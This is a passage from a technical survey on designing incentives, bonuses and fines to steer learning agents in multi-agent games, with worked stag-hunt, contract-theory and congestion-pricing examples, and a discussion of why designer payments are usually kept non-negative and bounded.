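| | Knows beforehand | Observes | Assumes that agents | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widmer and colleagues | a family of possible reward functions and their maximum | the population density, and one agent's path with noisy rewards | have no adaptive regret | non-negative, constant cap |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | the available actions and the range of payoffs | every agent's action | have no regret for each signal | non-negative, constant cap |
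| Yorulmaz and Başar | the game tree, but not the agents' payoffs | how each round ended | have no regret for each signal | non-negative, growing cap |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | how actions change the state, and the size of the noise | noisy records of the state and all actions | play the equilibrium exactly | taxes and subsidies |

Population densities may be the easiest of these observations to obtain, since traffic counters and sales figures measure something close to them. Individual rewards are harder to observe, especially if an agent's reward is its satisfaction rather than its income. The signal-based methods don't use reward observations, but they require agents to treat each signal as a separate problem.

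The strongest assumption about agents is in the pollution game, where they move straight to the equilibrium of each season's game instead of learning over time. For this to hold in practice, countries would have to either know one another's costs, which the planner does not know, or settle into the equilibrium before the planner takes its measurements.

None of the four methods covers a Markov game in which a few agents jointly change the state in ways the designer does not know. Widmer and colleagues learn unknown transitions, but only when each agent's next state does not depend on what the others do. The other three methods either assume the transitions are known or have no states. None of the four guarantees therefore applies to the two-day stag hunt with an undiscovered trail.

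## Computing incentives by anticipating the agents' response

The rules of k-implementation tell a designer how to reach a chosen outcome, but not which outcome is worth its price. A designer who can predict the agents' behaviour can search over the incentives directly. It describes them with a few numbers θ, such as the size of a bonus or the toll on each road, and works out how the agents would respond to each choice:

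maximise J(θ, π\*) over θ, where π\* is the agents' response to the rewards r + u_θ

J is the designer's objective, usually the value of the outcome minus the cost of the incentives. The response π\* may be an equilibrium or the result of a learning process. This is a bilevel problem, because the agents solve their own problems inside the designer's. Huang and colleagues' designer also anticipates the agents' response, but it plans a different reward for every point on their learning path. Most of the methods below compute a single incentive rule and evaluate it by the agents' final behavior.

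### The gradient through the response

A designer can improve θ in small steps if it knows how J changes with θ. By the chain rule,

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂π · dπ\*/dθ

The first term is the effect of θ if the agents' behaviour stays the same, and the second is the effect of the change in their behaviour.

Take a bonus θ for hunting in the stag hunt. If each agent hunts with probability p, hunting is better than gathering by D = 3p − 2 + θ. Agents who always pick the better action make the gradient useless. Two gatherers go on gathering until the bonus passes 2, so the derivative of their behaviour is zero, and then they switch all at once. Suppose instead that the agents usually pick the better action but sometimes make mistakes:

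p = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/τ))

A larger τ means more mistakes. D itself contains p, because each agent responds to the other. Differentiating both sides gives

dp/dθ = (p(1 − p)/τ) · (1 + 3·dp/dθ)

The 1 in the last bracket is the effect of the bonus itself, and 3·dp/dθ is the effect of having a partner who hunts more often. Solving for the derivative gives

dp/dθ = p(1 − p) / (τ − 3p(1 − p))

With τ = 1 and a bonus of θ = 0.5, the only equilibrium is p = ½, and dp/dθ is 0.25/0.25 = 1. If a hunting agent is worth 2 to the designer, the designer earns (2 − θ)p per agent. The derivative of this with respect to θ is −0.5 + 1.5·1 = +1, so the designer should raise the bonus. If the designer ignored the agents' effect on each other, it would calculate dp/dθ as 0.25 and the derivative as −0.5 + 1.5·0.25 = −0.125, and would lower the bonus instead.

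When the agents make fewer mistakes, with τ = 0.5, the same bonus of 0.5 gives three equilibria, in which they hunt about 7%, 50% and 93% of the time. The formula gives a derivative of 0.22 at the first and last, and −1 at the middle one. The designer cannot tell which derivative to use unless it knows which equilibrium the agents will reach. If they are at the lowest equilibrium and the bonus rises to about 0.71, that equilibrium disappears and they jump from hunting 21% of the time to 96%. As the bonus approaches that value, the formula's denominator goes to zero and the derivative goes to infinity.

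With many incentives and many agents, the denominator becomes a matrix that the designer has to invert. Some methods avoid this by simulating the agents' convergence and differentiating through every step. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) point out in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* that both approaches have relied on a unique Nash equilibrium.

### Refunding the agents' costs

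Sometimes the designer does not need a gradient. *Optimal Incentive Strategy in a Discounted Stochastic Stackelberg Game* (Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky, 2019) studies a manager who pays m producers and keeps the revenue. The state could be the market price, and the actions are the amounts produced. Producer i has a cost gᵢ(s, a), which is zero if it produces nothing, and the manager's payments cannot be negative. The producers play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting Markov game, and the manager plans for the equilibrium that is worst for the manager.

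The manager first pretends that it does all the producing and bears all the costs itself. Maximising revenue minus costs is then an ordinary Markov decision process, and its solution gives each producer a target action uᵢ(s) in every state. The manager pays producer i

gᵢ(s, a) + (ε(1 − γ)/m) · max(0, 1 − |aᵢ − uᵢ(s)|)

The first term refunds the producer's cost for any action, so only the second term, a small premium, affects which action the producer chooses. The premium is highest at the target action regardless of what the other producers do, so the game has a single equilibrium. The premiums cost the manager a total of ε over the infinite run.

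Suppose the price is always 10 and making *a* units costs a producer *a*². The surplus is largest at 5 units, where the revenue is 50 and the cost is 25. The manager reimburses the producer's cost and keeps almost all of the remaining 25. The manager cannot earn more than the total surplus, because a producer can always avoid a loss by making nothing, in which case it has no costs and cannot receive a negative payment.

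The refund serves the same purpose as Widmer and colleagues' top-up. But the 2019 theorem applies only to agents whose payoff from the game, apart from payments, is a cost they can avoid. This excludes players in a stag hunt, because they earn rewards from the game itself.

### Simulating agents until they settle

In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) found the agents' response by simulating it. Their designer picks a set of incentives, lets simulated agents learn until they settle, and scores the outcome against its objective. It then chooses the next set using Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching with few trials. The search uses only the score of each trial, so it needs no derivatives. The designer must still know what the agents want, for example that drivers want to arrive quickly.

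Incentives can be bonuses or tolls. The paper describes a fixed budget, but its objective subtracts λ times the sum of all incentives instead of capping spending. Tolls count as negative in this sum.

In one experiment, drivers crossed a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads modelled on part of London. After 150 trials, the designer had found tolls on three roads that spread the traffic and raised the drivers' total welfare. The drivers learned from scratch in every trial, so if each trial lasted 6,000 learning steps, as in the run that the paper plots, the search took 900,000 steps. In another experiment, 2,000 agents chose where to position themselves, as freelance taxi drivers do, and preferred popular places without too many others nearby. The designer wanted a different distribution, and over 200 trials the divergence between the agents' distribution and the desired one fell almost to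 zero.

The method's theory concerns Markov potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. This potential depends on policies, unlike the potentials in reward shaping, which depend on states. Mguni and colleagues argue that the equilibria of such a game change continuously with the incentives, which would guarantee that the search has a best solution to find. The stag hunt is a counterexample, since it is a potential game and joint gathering abruptly stops being an equilibrium when the hunting bonus passes 2. A trial-and-error search can still handle such a jump. The more practical risk is that the simulated agents settle on a different equilibrium from the real ones.

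### Looking one learning step ahead

A designer can also choose incentives by predicting how they will change the agents' next update, without computing the final equilibrium. In 2018, Tobias Baumann, Thore Graepel and John Shawe-Taylor built a planner of this kind for two-player matrix games. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to Markov games using neural networks. The agents play, update their policies once on rewards that include the incentives, and play again. The designer then differentiates the outcome of the second round through the agents' update to improve its incentives. This requires the agents' policy parameters and gradients, or a model of the agents fitted to their behaviour.

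A single learning step has a well-defined derivative with respect to the incentives, however many equilibria the game has. For natural policy gradient in the stag hunt, the derivative is αp(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of hunting. This is 0.0025 for the coin-tossers with α = 0.01. The drawback is that looking one step ahead ignores later benefits. Raising the hunting bonus by 1 immediately costs the designer an expected 0.5 per agent and makes each agent only 0.25 percentage points more likely to hunt in the next round. The bonus therefore seems not worth paying unless the designer values a hunting agent at more than 200, even though about 110 in total would be enough to get both agents to hunt permanently.

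The method still worked in Escape Room, a small game in which agents earn 10 for leaving through a door, but only if m others pull a lever and lose 1 each. The designer could pay each agent between 0 and 2, and its score was the agents' total reward minus its payments. The best possible score is just under 3·10 − 2 − 2 = 26 with five agents and m = 2, and just under 40 with ten agents and m = 5. The method approximately reached both. In a two-agent version, the designer learned to pay the lever-puller slightly more than 1 and the other agent nothing. The k-implementation formula gives the same payment, since a lever-puller would gain 1 by stopping.

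Yang and colleagues compared this approach with a designer that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. That designer succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for its training settings. An incentive changes the agents' behaviour only in later episodes, so the designer's score in the current episode does not show whether the incentive helped.

The short-sightedness showed up in a simulated economy, where the designer set tax rates between 0 and 100% for seven income brackets and the agents shared the revenue equally. The designer's score was productivity multiplied by equality. In one run with agents who had already learned to work without taxes, the designer quickly imposed heavy taxes on the most skilled. Incomes became nearly equal, and the score peaked around episode 1,300. Then the agents stopped earning, and economic activity was lowest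 near episode 8,900. The designer eventually changed its rates, and productivity recovered. When the agents started untrained, the designer's tax policies scored higher than both the US federal rates and a planner that used ordinary reinforcement learning, over four runs each.

### When the agents have several possible responses

Two papers from 2026 deal with the problem of multiple responses by fixing in advance which one the designer should expect.

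Thoma and colleagues replace Nash equilibria with correlated equilibria. Any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so exactly one has the highest entropy. If the agents may fall short of a best response by a small margin (0.01 in the experiments), the highest-entropy equilibrium has a derivative for almost every choice of incentives. Thoma and colleagues first train a neural network, which they call a differentiable equilibrium block, to predict this equilibrium for any two-player game with up to 16 actions per player. A second network then learns to propose incentives, using gradients that pass through the first.

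The most random equilibrium can be a poor forecast of what learners do. In the stag hunt without a bonus, both agents hunt 37% of the time in this equilibrium, both gather 26% of the time, and one does each in the remaining 37%. Each agent therefore hunts 55% of the time. With a bonus of 1 for hunting, each agent hunts only 45% of the time in the most random equilibrium, so a designer who relied on it would conclude that the bonus discourages hunting. Yet the same bonus moves two natural policy gradient learners towards joint hunting when they start by choosing each action with equal probability. Thoma and colleagues defend using the most random equilibrium as cautious, because it doesn't assume that agents will play the equilibrium that suits the designer best.

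The experiments test the method on a contract problem and a scheduling problem. In the contract problem, the designer sees only the result of the agents' work. For example, a father comes home to a Christmas tree and does not know which of his two children helped put it up. His payments can depend on the state of the tree but not on who did what, and they cannot be negative. In the scheduling problem, two agents each choose a machine for their job, and the designer wants the busiest machine to finish sooner. Here the designer can only tax the agents. The table compares results at the predicted equilibrium with those at the equilibrium an exact solver found for the same incentives. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents must decide whether to follow their recommendation before they see it.

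| Problem and equilibrium | Average change, predicted | Average change, exact | Cases without harm, predicted | Cases without harm, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (designer's profit), correlated | +0.25 | +0.05 | 79% | 52% |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | +0.33 | +0.20 | 83% | 75% |
| Scheduling (finishing time), correlated | −0.34 | −0.10 | 88% | 57% |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated | −0.21 | −0.05 | 99% | 84% |

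Most of the improvement disappears in three of the four rows. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the second network learned to exploit errors in the first, and suggest training the first network further on the games the second produces. A local search that started from the network's contracts and used the exact solver found better ones, raising the gain for correlated equilibria from 0.05 to 0.29.

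Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a simpler setting in which the agents do not affect one another. Each follower solves its own Markov decision process, and only the designer's reward depends on what the followers do together. Wei and colleagues assume that a follower with several optimal policies picks the one the designer likes best. They turn the followers' problem into a constraint that each follower must do as well as it could under the payments on offer. The designer then adjusts payments and policies together, without inverting a matrix. The gradient with respect to payments is easy to compute, because raising the payment for an action increases a follower's value in proportion to how often it takes that action.

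The method guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, and there may be many such points. In one example, the first follower will change its destination for a payment of 1 and the second for a payment of 2. The designer gains 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do. After payments, the designer earns 0 by paying nobody, 4 by paying only the first follower, 3 by paying only the second, and 3 by paying both. All four are stationary points. A designer who starts by paying nothing stays there, because a slightly higher payment costs money without changing either follower's destination.

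The same thing happened in the main experiment. Two robots moved around a six-by-six grid and earned 10 for reaching one goal or 8 for reaching either of two others. The designer wanted the robots to go to the goals worth 8, so it offered each robot a payment, initially 2, for reaching one of them. The designer subtracted a tenth of the payments offered from its own score.

| Policies at the start | Final payments | Designer's value | Value after costs |
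|---|---|---|---|
| The robots' own best responses | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| The policies that are best for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to reach a lesser goal, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The search did well only when it started from the behaviour the designer wanted, so the designer in effect still had to choose a target first.

The five methods differ in what they let the designer do with its incentives:

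| | How the designer obtains the response | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky | makes one action best in every state | non-negative and bounded, but with no common cap |
| Mguni and colleagues | simulates agents until they settle | bonuses or tolls, with their sum in the objective |
| Yang and colleagues | follows one learning step | from 0 to 2, or taxes with shared revenue |
| Thoma and colleagues | predicts the most random correlated equilibrium | non-negative payments in contracts; only taxes in scheduling |
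| Wei and colleagues | requires every follower to respond optimally | non-negative, with a bound on their overall size |

### Agents who pay one another

Players can also try to influence each other's learning, in which case whoever gives the rewards has a stake in the game. In 2020 Jiachen Yang and others proposed LIO, short for "learning to incentivize others", in which each agent learns what rewards to give the rest. The designer that looks one learning step ahead is a centralised version of LIO.

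In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) ask when such payments are in a player's interest. In their model, each player has a no-regret learning agent play the game and decides beforehand what this agent will pay the others for each outcome. Payments are non-negative, below a large cap, and deducted from the payer's earnings.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two learning agents end up defecting and earn 1 each. An outside designer would have to pay 4 per round for mutual cooperation. One of the players could get it for 2, because she has to pay only the other player's agent and can keep her own cooperating by making it give money away whenever it defects. But she would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, no more than before. She does better by promising the other agent slightly more than 1 for cooperating while her own agent defects. She then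 earns almost 4 and the other player slightly more than 1, for a total of 5. A designer who cared about the total would have chosen mutual cooperation, which is worth 6.

This conflict is weaker if the best outcome for the group is already an equilibrium. When two players' agents are stuck gathering in a stag hunt, each player earns 2, and either player could get both agents to hunt by promising payments whose average cost approaches zero. Kolumbus and colleagues prove more generally that if the agents end up with a lower total payoff than some pure Nash equilibrium offers, at least one player gains by paying for that equilibrium. With two players, any equilibrium in their choice of payments leaves both at least as well off as they would be without payments, because a player who was worse off could refund whatever she received and stop paying. This guarantee can fail with three or more players,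 since two can make a deal at the expense of a third.

Outsiders, such as an auctioneer, can lose as well. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the bidder who values the item most can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero. The auctioneer's average revenue then goes to zero. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose agents use certain common algorithms, if only the stronger bidder makes payments, she does best by offering the weaker bidder half of his valuation whenever he bids zero, which cuts the auctioneer's revenue by more than half. An outside designer with the same power over the agents' rewards would have no reason to do this unless it wanted the auctioneer to lose.

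Other methods use fixed rules for exchanging rewards, which agents follow whether or not doing so benefits them. The size of the rewards then matters. Under one such rule, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice. If all the payoffs become ten times as large, a token must be worth at least 10, although the game is otherwise the same.

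Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, remove the fixed value. Under their rule, DRIVE, an agent who does at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that amount. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If one agent defects and earns 5 while the other earns 0, the difference is −5, and the two swap rewards. Cooperation is then better whatever the other agent does, and this remains true if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten. Unlike the payments in Kolumbus and colleagues' model, these adjustments include penalties, and only the game's rewards limit their size.

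Altmann and colleagues trained agents 20 times in each of several games with up to 12 players while the rewards grew, shrank or jumped. With DRIVE, cooperation fell only briefly, when the rewards came close to zero. With MATE, it fell in all but one case, and with LIO, it fell in every game except one with four players. When the rewards stayed constant, MATE did about as well as DRIVE.

DRIVE depends on honest reports from agents that may have a reason not to give them. A defector that neither sends nor answers messages keeps its reward of 5, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

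## Why designer rewards are kept non-negative and bounded, and what changes when they are not

Penalties like DRIVE's are unusual in work on steering, where the designer's rewards nearly always lie between zero and a cap. Researchers say little about why. Huang and colleagues mention "practical concerns" and add that the constraint is standard. In a footnote, Widmer and colleagues call the constraint limited liability and cite a 1990 paper by the economist Robert Innes and two earlier steering papers, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues define payments as non-negative without giving a reason, though they build on k-implementation, where the designer is an outsider who cannot make anyone pay.

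The constraint matters more than these brief remarks suggest, because some of Zhang and colleagues' impossibility results fail without it.

### Limited liability in contract theory

Limited liability means that an agent's payment may not fall below a floor. Economists adopted it partly because contracts are too easy to design without it. Suppose a principal sees the result of an agent's work but not the effort, and both care only about their average income. The principal can then sell the agent the project at a fixed price. The agent keeps every gain from working harder, so it chooses the efficient effort, and the principal sets the price high enough to take the entire surplus.

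*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a project that yields 0, 1 or 7. Without effort it yields nothing. If the agent spends 1 on effort, the average yield is 4, and if the agent spends 2, it is 6. If the agent buys the project for 4, the agent chooses the greater effort and breaks even on average, while the principal gets 4. But one time in six the yield is only 1, and the agent loses 3 on the purchase in addition to the 2 spent on effort. If payments to the agent cannot be negative, a condition called limited liability, the best contract pays the agent 3 for a yield of 7 and nothing otherwise, and the principal's average profit falls to 3.5. Dütting and colleagues write that limited liability rules out "trivial but unrealistic solutions".

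Other models show the same pattern. *Buying Opinions* (2022) proves that a principal can motivate a risk-neutral agent at the lowest conceivable cost if payments to the agent have no floor. In *Anonymous Contracts* (2026), removing the floor lets the principal extract all the surplus whenever the agents' chances of success differ. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), the best contract without a floor generally fines an agent whose results suggest low effort. A floor of zero rules out the fine, and the agent can then earn more than the minimum it would accept.

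A floor can also make the principal choose a less efficient outcome. *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent* (Sappington, 1983) studies an agent who signs a contract, then learns how productive it is, and then chooses how much to produce. In his example, producing x costs the agent x² in a bad state and x²/4 in a good one. The states are equally likely, and each unit is worth 1 to the principal.

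| Contract | Output (bad, good) | Payment to agent (bad, good) | Principal's average profit | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.5, 2 | −0.125, 1.375 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Agent may leave after learning the state; output stays efficient | 0.5, 2 | 0.25, 1.19 | 0.531 | 0.094 |
| Agent may leave; best contract for the principal | 0.29, 2 | 0.08, 1.06 | 0.571 | 0.031 |

When the agent may leave, the principal has to pay a productive agent extra, or the agent would produce the smaller amount and pretend that conditions were bad. To make this pretence less rewarding, the principal asks for less in the bad state and so gives up some valuable output. Sappington notes that real contracts limit liability in ways such as bankruptcy clauses, and that a society may want to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. Such limits do not always cause this loss. Park (1995), in *Incentive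 Contracting under Limited Liability*, studies how well performance bonuses can achieve the efficient result when selling the project is impossible.

Innes's 1990 paper is about a borrower whose effort affects the yield R of a project. The borrower keeps w(R), where

0 ≤ w(R) ≤ R

The lender can therefore take at most the entire yield, and cannot pay the borrower more than the project earned. Within these limits, the strongest incentive is to give the borrower the whole yield when it is above a cutoff and nothing when it is below. *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments* (Kadan and Swinkels, 2004) summarises the better-known result that the best contract is ordinary debt if the contract must also be monotone, meaning that a higher yield never reduces the lender's share.

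Innes sets a lower floor on payments than the steering papers do. His lender can take everything the project earned. A designer with the same power could take back an agent's own reward r, so the steering reward u could go as low as −r. The steering papers require u ≥ 0, so agents keep everything they earn from the game.

### Inability to pay, refusal to take part, and payments that cancel

Some agents cannot pay the designer. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) gives the example of an employee who must receive the legal minimum wage however badly the work goes. Kadan and Swinkels add that tax law may treat negative payments differently, and that cutting base pay to make room for bonuses can hurt morale. These reasons justify a minimum payment for every outcome, but they depend on who the agents are. For example, they don't rule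 out a city fining drivers, or negative rewards for simulated agents, which have no money to lose.

An agent may also refuse to take part if it expects to do better elsewhere. Preventing this requires a minimum on the agent's average payoff, not on each payment. The sale at a price of 4 meets such a minimum because the agent breaks even on average, but it violates a floor of zero on each payment. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) treats the two conditions separately, then connects them by adding an action that lets the agent leave with no reward or cost. An agent who has that action and never receives a negative payment can always secure a payoff of at least zero. Most steering models have no such action, so their agents cannot leave, however much the designer fines them.

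The remaining reason is that Huang and colleagues measure the designer's cost by adding up expected steering rewards. Widmer and colleagues remark that this total reflects the strength of the steering because the rewards are non-negative. If the designer could also fine agents, a bonus of 5 in one state and a fine of 5 in another could add up to a cost of zero. Worse, the designer could raise its objective just by imposing fines. In Huang and colleagues' stag hunt, β is 25 and the highest final score is 10, so the outcome adds at most 250 to the objective. Fining both agents 10 in each of 500 rounds, whatever they did, would add 10,000 without changing what they learned.

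A different measure of cost would prevent fines from cancelling bonuses without requiring rewards to be non-negative. SIAR-MPC, for example, penalises the squared size of its incentives, so bonuses and fines both add to the cost.

### Caps and budgets

Zhang and colleagues limit payments mainly because a designer with unlimited payments could buy any outcome. A cap also keeps their assumption about the agents meaningful. The regret they allow grows with the largest possible payment, so a designer who may pay 100 has to tolerate much more regret than one who may pay 1. For Huang and colleagues, the cap bounds the set of rewards the designer searches.

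Employers also face upper limits on pay. Kadan and Swinkels observe that a firm can hardly pay a manager more than the firm is worth, and may not want its salespeople to earn more than their supervisors. In the 1980s, Swedish labour law set both minimum and maximum pay for particular professions.

In a game with a fixed number of steps, how strong the incentives can be depends on the difference between the smallest and largest payments allowed. Payments between 0 and 3 allow the same incentives as payments between −3 and 0, because adding 3 to every payment does not affect learning. Payments between −3 and 3 allow incentives twice as strong.

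#### A budget for promised bonuses

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies how a principal should spend a fixed budget B to influence a single agent. The principal might be a navigation app that encourages drivers to try quieter roads. It offers non-negative bonuses for actions in particular states, and the offered bonuses can total at most B. The agent then chooses its best policy and breaks ties in the principal's favour.

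In one example, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. A second path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal, and the principal's favourite is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the principal. With a budget of 1, the principal can make up the agent's loss on the second path and so get 3.5. A budget of 2 would be enough to make up the agent's loss on the principal's favourite.

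Randomness makes the problem hard. Suppose a driver arrives at one of three junctions, each with probability 1/3. Turning left costs the driver 3 at the first, 3 at the second and 5 at the third, and is worth 4, 4 and 7 to the principal. With a budget of 6, the principal should pay for left turns at the first two junctions, which are worth 8 together, rather than at the third, which is worth 7. With many junctions, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, which is NP-hard.

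The budget covers all the rewards the principal promises, including those it never pays. The principal sets aside 6 but pays only 2 on average, because the driver reaches only one junction. Ben-Porat and colleagues say their methods also work when the budget limits the payments actually made.

Fast approximation algorithms exist for two kinds of problem. When the states form a tree, with chance deciding some of the branches, one algorithm matches the best result possible with budget B by spending slightly more than B. The smallest sufficient bonuses leave the agent exactly as well off as it was without them, so the algorithm can work back from the ends of the tree without recalculating how later bonuses affect the agent's earlier choices. When nothing is random, a second algorithm approximates all the combinations of utility that the principal and the agent can reach. With H steps and a chosen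 precision ε, it exceeds the budget by at most Hε and comes within Hε of the best result.

A principal who could fine the driver would not face this problem. Fines slightly above 3, 3 and 5 for turning right would make the driver turn left everywhere, so the principal would neither pay nor collect anything. The driver would bear the cost of the left turns, about 3.7 per trip on average.

### The same incentive as a bonus and as a fine

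In the stag hunt, a designer can make hunting (H) dominant by promising 3 to an agent who hunts while its partner gathers (G). It can also do so by fining each agent 3 when both gather. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner hunts | Partner gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **H, with the bonus** | 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| **G, with the bonus** | 4 | 2 |
| **H, with the fine** | 5 | 0 |
| **G, with the fine** | 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

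With either the bonus or the fine, hunting earns an agent 1 more than gathering whatever its partner does, and the designer neither pays nor collects anything once both hunt. The incentives are identical because, when the partner gathers, the agent's payoffs from hunting and gathering are both 3 lower under the fine than under the bonus. The agent does not control its partner, so it cannot avoid this reduction by changing its own action.

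The bonus and the fine differ in what the designer pays or collects. If each agent hunts with probability 1/3, an agent hunts alone with probability 2/9, so the bonus costs the designer an average of 2/3 per agent. Both agents gather with probability 4/9, so the fine brings in an average of 4/3 per agent. Each agent's total averages 3 with the bonus, 1 with the fine, and 2.33 with neither.

Natural policy gradient learners follow the same path under both rules. If they start by choosing hunting or gathering with equal probability, and α = 0.01, the designer eventually pays a total of about 300 in bonuses or collects about 117 in fines. If each hunter then gathers by mistake 1% of the time, keeping the bonus in place costs the designer about 0.06 per round, while keeping the fine takes only 0.0006 per round from the agents.

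This equivalence fails if the agents can leave the game. Suppose an agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed payoff of 2, and its partner hunts with probability 1/3. With the bonus, hunting is worth 3.67 and gathering 2.67, so the agent hunts. With the fine, hunting is worth 1.67 and gathering 0.67, both less than the 2 from staying at home, so the agent stays at home.

### The impossibility results with fines

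Zhang and colleagues prove that no constant cap works in every game under trajectory feedback, using a stag hunt with n agents in which a random draw sometimes picks one agent to act alone. They do not consider fines.

Suppose the designer fines an agent f for gathering when the draw picks that agent alone. The designer can see when this happens. Gathering then earns ½ − f in that situation and hunting earns 0. When the draw picks the whole group, hunting earns 1 if all the others hunt, which has some probability Q, and gathering earns 0. Each agent is alone with probability 1/(n + 1), and the draw picks the group with the same probability. Hunting is therefore better than gathering by

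(Q + f − ½) / (n + 1)

Any fine f above ½ makes hunting dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the others do. A fine of 0.6 is therefore enough for any number of agents. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' proof, who play an equilibrium in every round, would hunt from the start and never pay the fine. Other agents with vanishing regret would gather in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, so the average fine would also shrink to zero. The impossibility result therefore depends on the ban on negative payments.

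A bonus of 0.6 for hunting in the same situation would create the same incentive, but with eight agents it would cost the designer about 0.53 every round once they all hunt.

The designer could also make hunting dominant under Innes's floor, by taking back the ½ that an agent earns by gathering alone and adding a tiny bonus for hunting alone. No agent would end a round below zero, and the bonus could shrink towards zero over longer runs.

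#### A fine that works in every game

The idea extends to any pure target in any game tree with rewards between 0 and 1. The designer subtracts 2 from an agent's reward whenever the agent's moves depart from its target strategy, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged.

1. Until an agent first departs from its target strategy, play is the same as if it were following that strategy.
2. After departing, it can gain at most 1 from the game, and it pays 2. Each departure therefore leaves it at least 1 worse off than following the target would have, whatever the others do.
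3. The fine widens the range of rewards from 1 to 3, so the agent's total regret is at most 3R(T). It can therefore depart in at most a share 3R(T)/T of the rounds.

With two agents and R(T) = √T, the fine brings the directness gap to at most 0.012 after a million rounds, and the designer never pays anything. Zhang and colleagues' rule for the same kind of feedback needs a growing cap and gives much weaker bounds. The fine also works when the target is not an equilibrium. In contract theory, limited liability rules out easy solutions like this.

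#### Fixed budgets and mixed targets

Zhang and colleagues' proof that a designer with a fixed total budget cannot steer also relies on the ban on fines. In the stag hunt with payoffs divided by 5, fining each player 0.6 when both gather makes hunting better than gathering by 0.2 whatever the partner does, so the designer needs no budget.

This result depends on what the budget counts. If it limits the total absolute value of all payments, positive and negative, the impossibility result holds again. To stop joint gathering from being an equilibrium, the payment for hunting alone must exceed the payment for joint gathering by more than 0.4, so at least one of the two must exceed 0.2 in absolute value. As in the original proof, the agents can play the outcome with that payment whenever this happens. Each such round uses more than 0.2 of the budget, so a budget of B lasts for fewer than 5B of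 them, and the agents gather in all the others.

With signed payments, a designer can also reach a mixed target without private recommendations, but only because the payments cancel. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two agents each earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they differ, and the designer wants both to choose by coin toss. The designer could charge the first agent 2 for a match and pay it 2 for a mismatch. This turns the game into matching pennies, where the average play of any two no-regret learners approaches the coin-toss outcome. The average net payment approaches zero, but the average absolute payment stays at 2 per round.

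### Charging for congestion

Some designs do charge learning agents. Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the cost it imposes on others. Kveiborg (2002) points out in *The Use Of Mechanism Design In The Regulation Of Congestion Price* that a planner must know what congestion costs to set such a tax. Farokhi and Johansson (2015) recount William Vickrey's proposal to bill drivers for each trip through electronic units in their vehicles, and cite Stockholm in describing how congestion pricing has since developed in practice.

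In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002), William Sandholm applies such charges to drivers who are still adjusting their behaviour. The planner prices each route without asking drivers about their preferences. Sandholm proves that drivers who follow any reasonable short-sighted adjustment process eventually behave efficiently.

The earlier example of two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost x is the share of drivers who use it, shows how this can work. With a toll of x on the second road, a driver who switches to it gains 1 − 2x. The total cost to all drivers, excluding the toll, is x² + (1 − x), which also falls at a rate of 1 − 2x as drivers join the second road. Both signs reverse when drivers leave it, so a driver's gain from switching always equals the reduction in total cost. Drivers who move to whichever road costs them less, toll included, therefore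 keep reducing the total until they split evenly, without planning ahead or knowing what others want.

This argument could fail if the total had several low points, because drivers might settle at one that isn't the lowest. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) rules this out with a concavity condition on the agents' total payoff, and proves that behaviour then converges to the efficient outcome from every starting point. The planner can have limited information about preferences and needs to distinguish individuals only by their actions. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) extends the approach to random adjustment.

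At the even split, the toll raises an average of 0.25 per driver. Every driver still has a cost of 1, because the toll offsets any time saved. If the planner returns 0.25 to each driver whichever road they take, everyone's cost falls to 0.75. A subsidy of x for taking the first road would lead to the same split, but the planner would have to pay an average of 0.25 per driver in every round. The subsidy might also encourage more people to drive, which the example excludes by fixing the number of drivers.

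### Rewriting the rewards of a Markov game

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer raise or lower any reward in a two-player zero-sum Markov game, as long as the new reward stays between −b and b. The designer wants a chosen pair of policies to be the only equilibrium and the game's value to fall in a chosen range, while minimizing the distance between the old and new rewards. A reduction can therefore count as much as an increase, and changes count even for outcomes that the players never reach.

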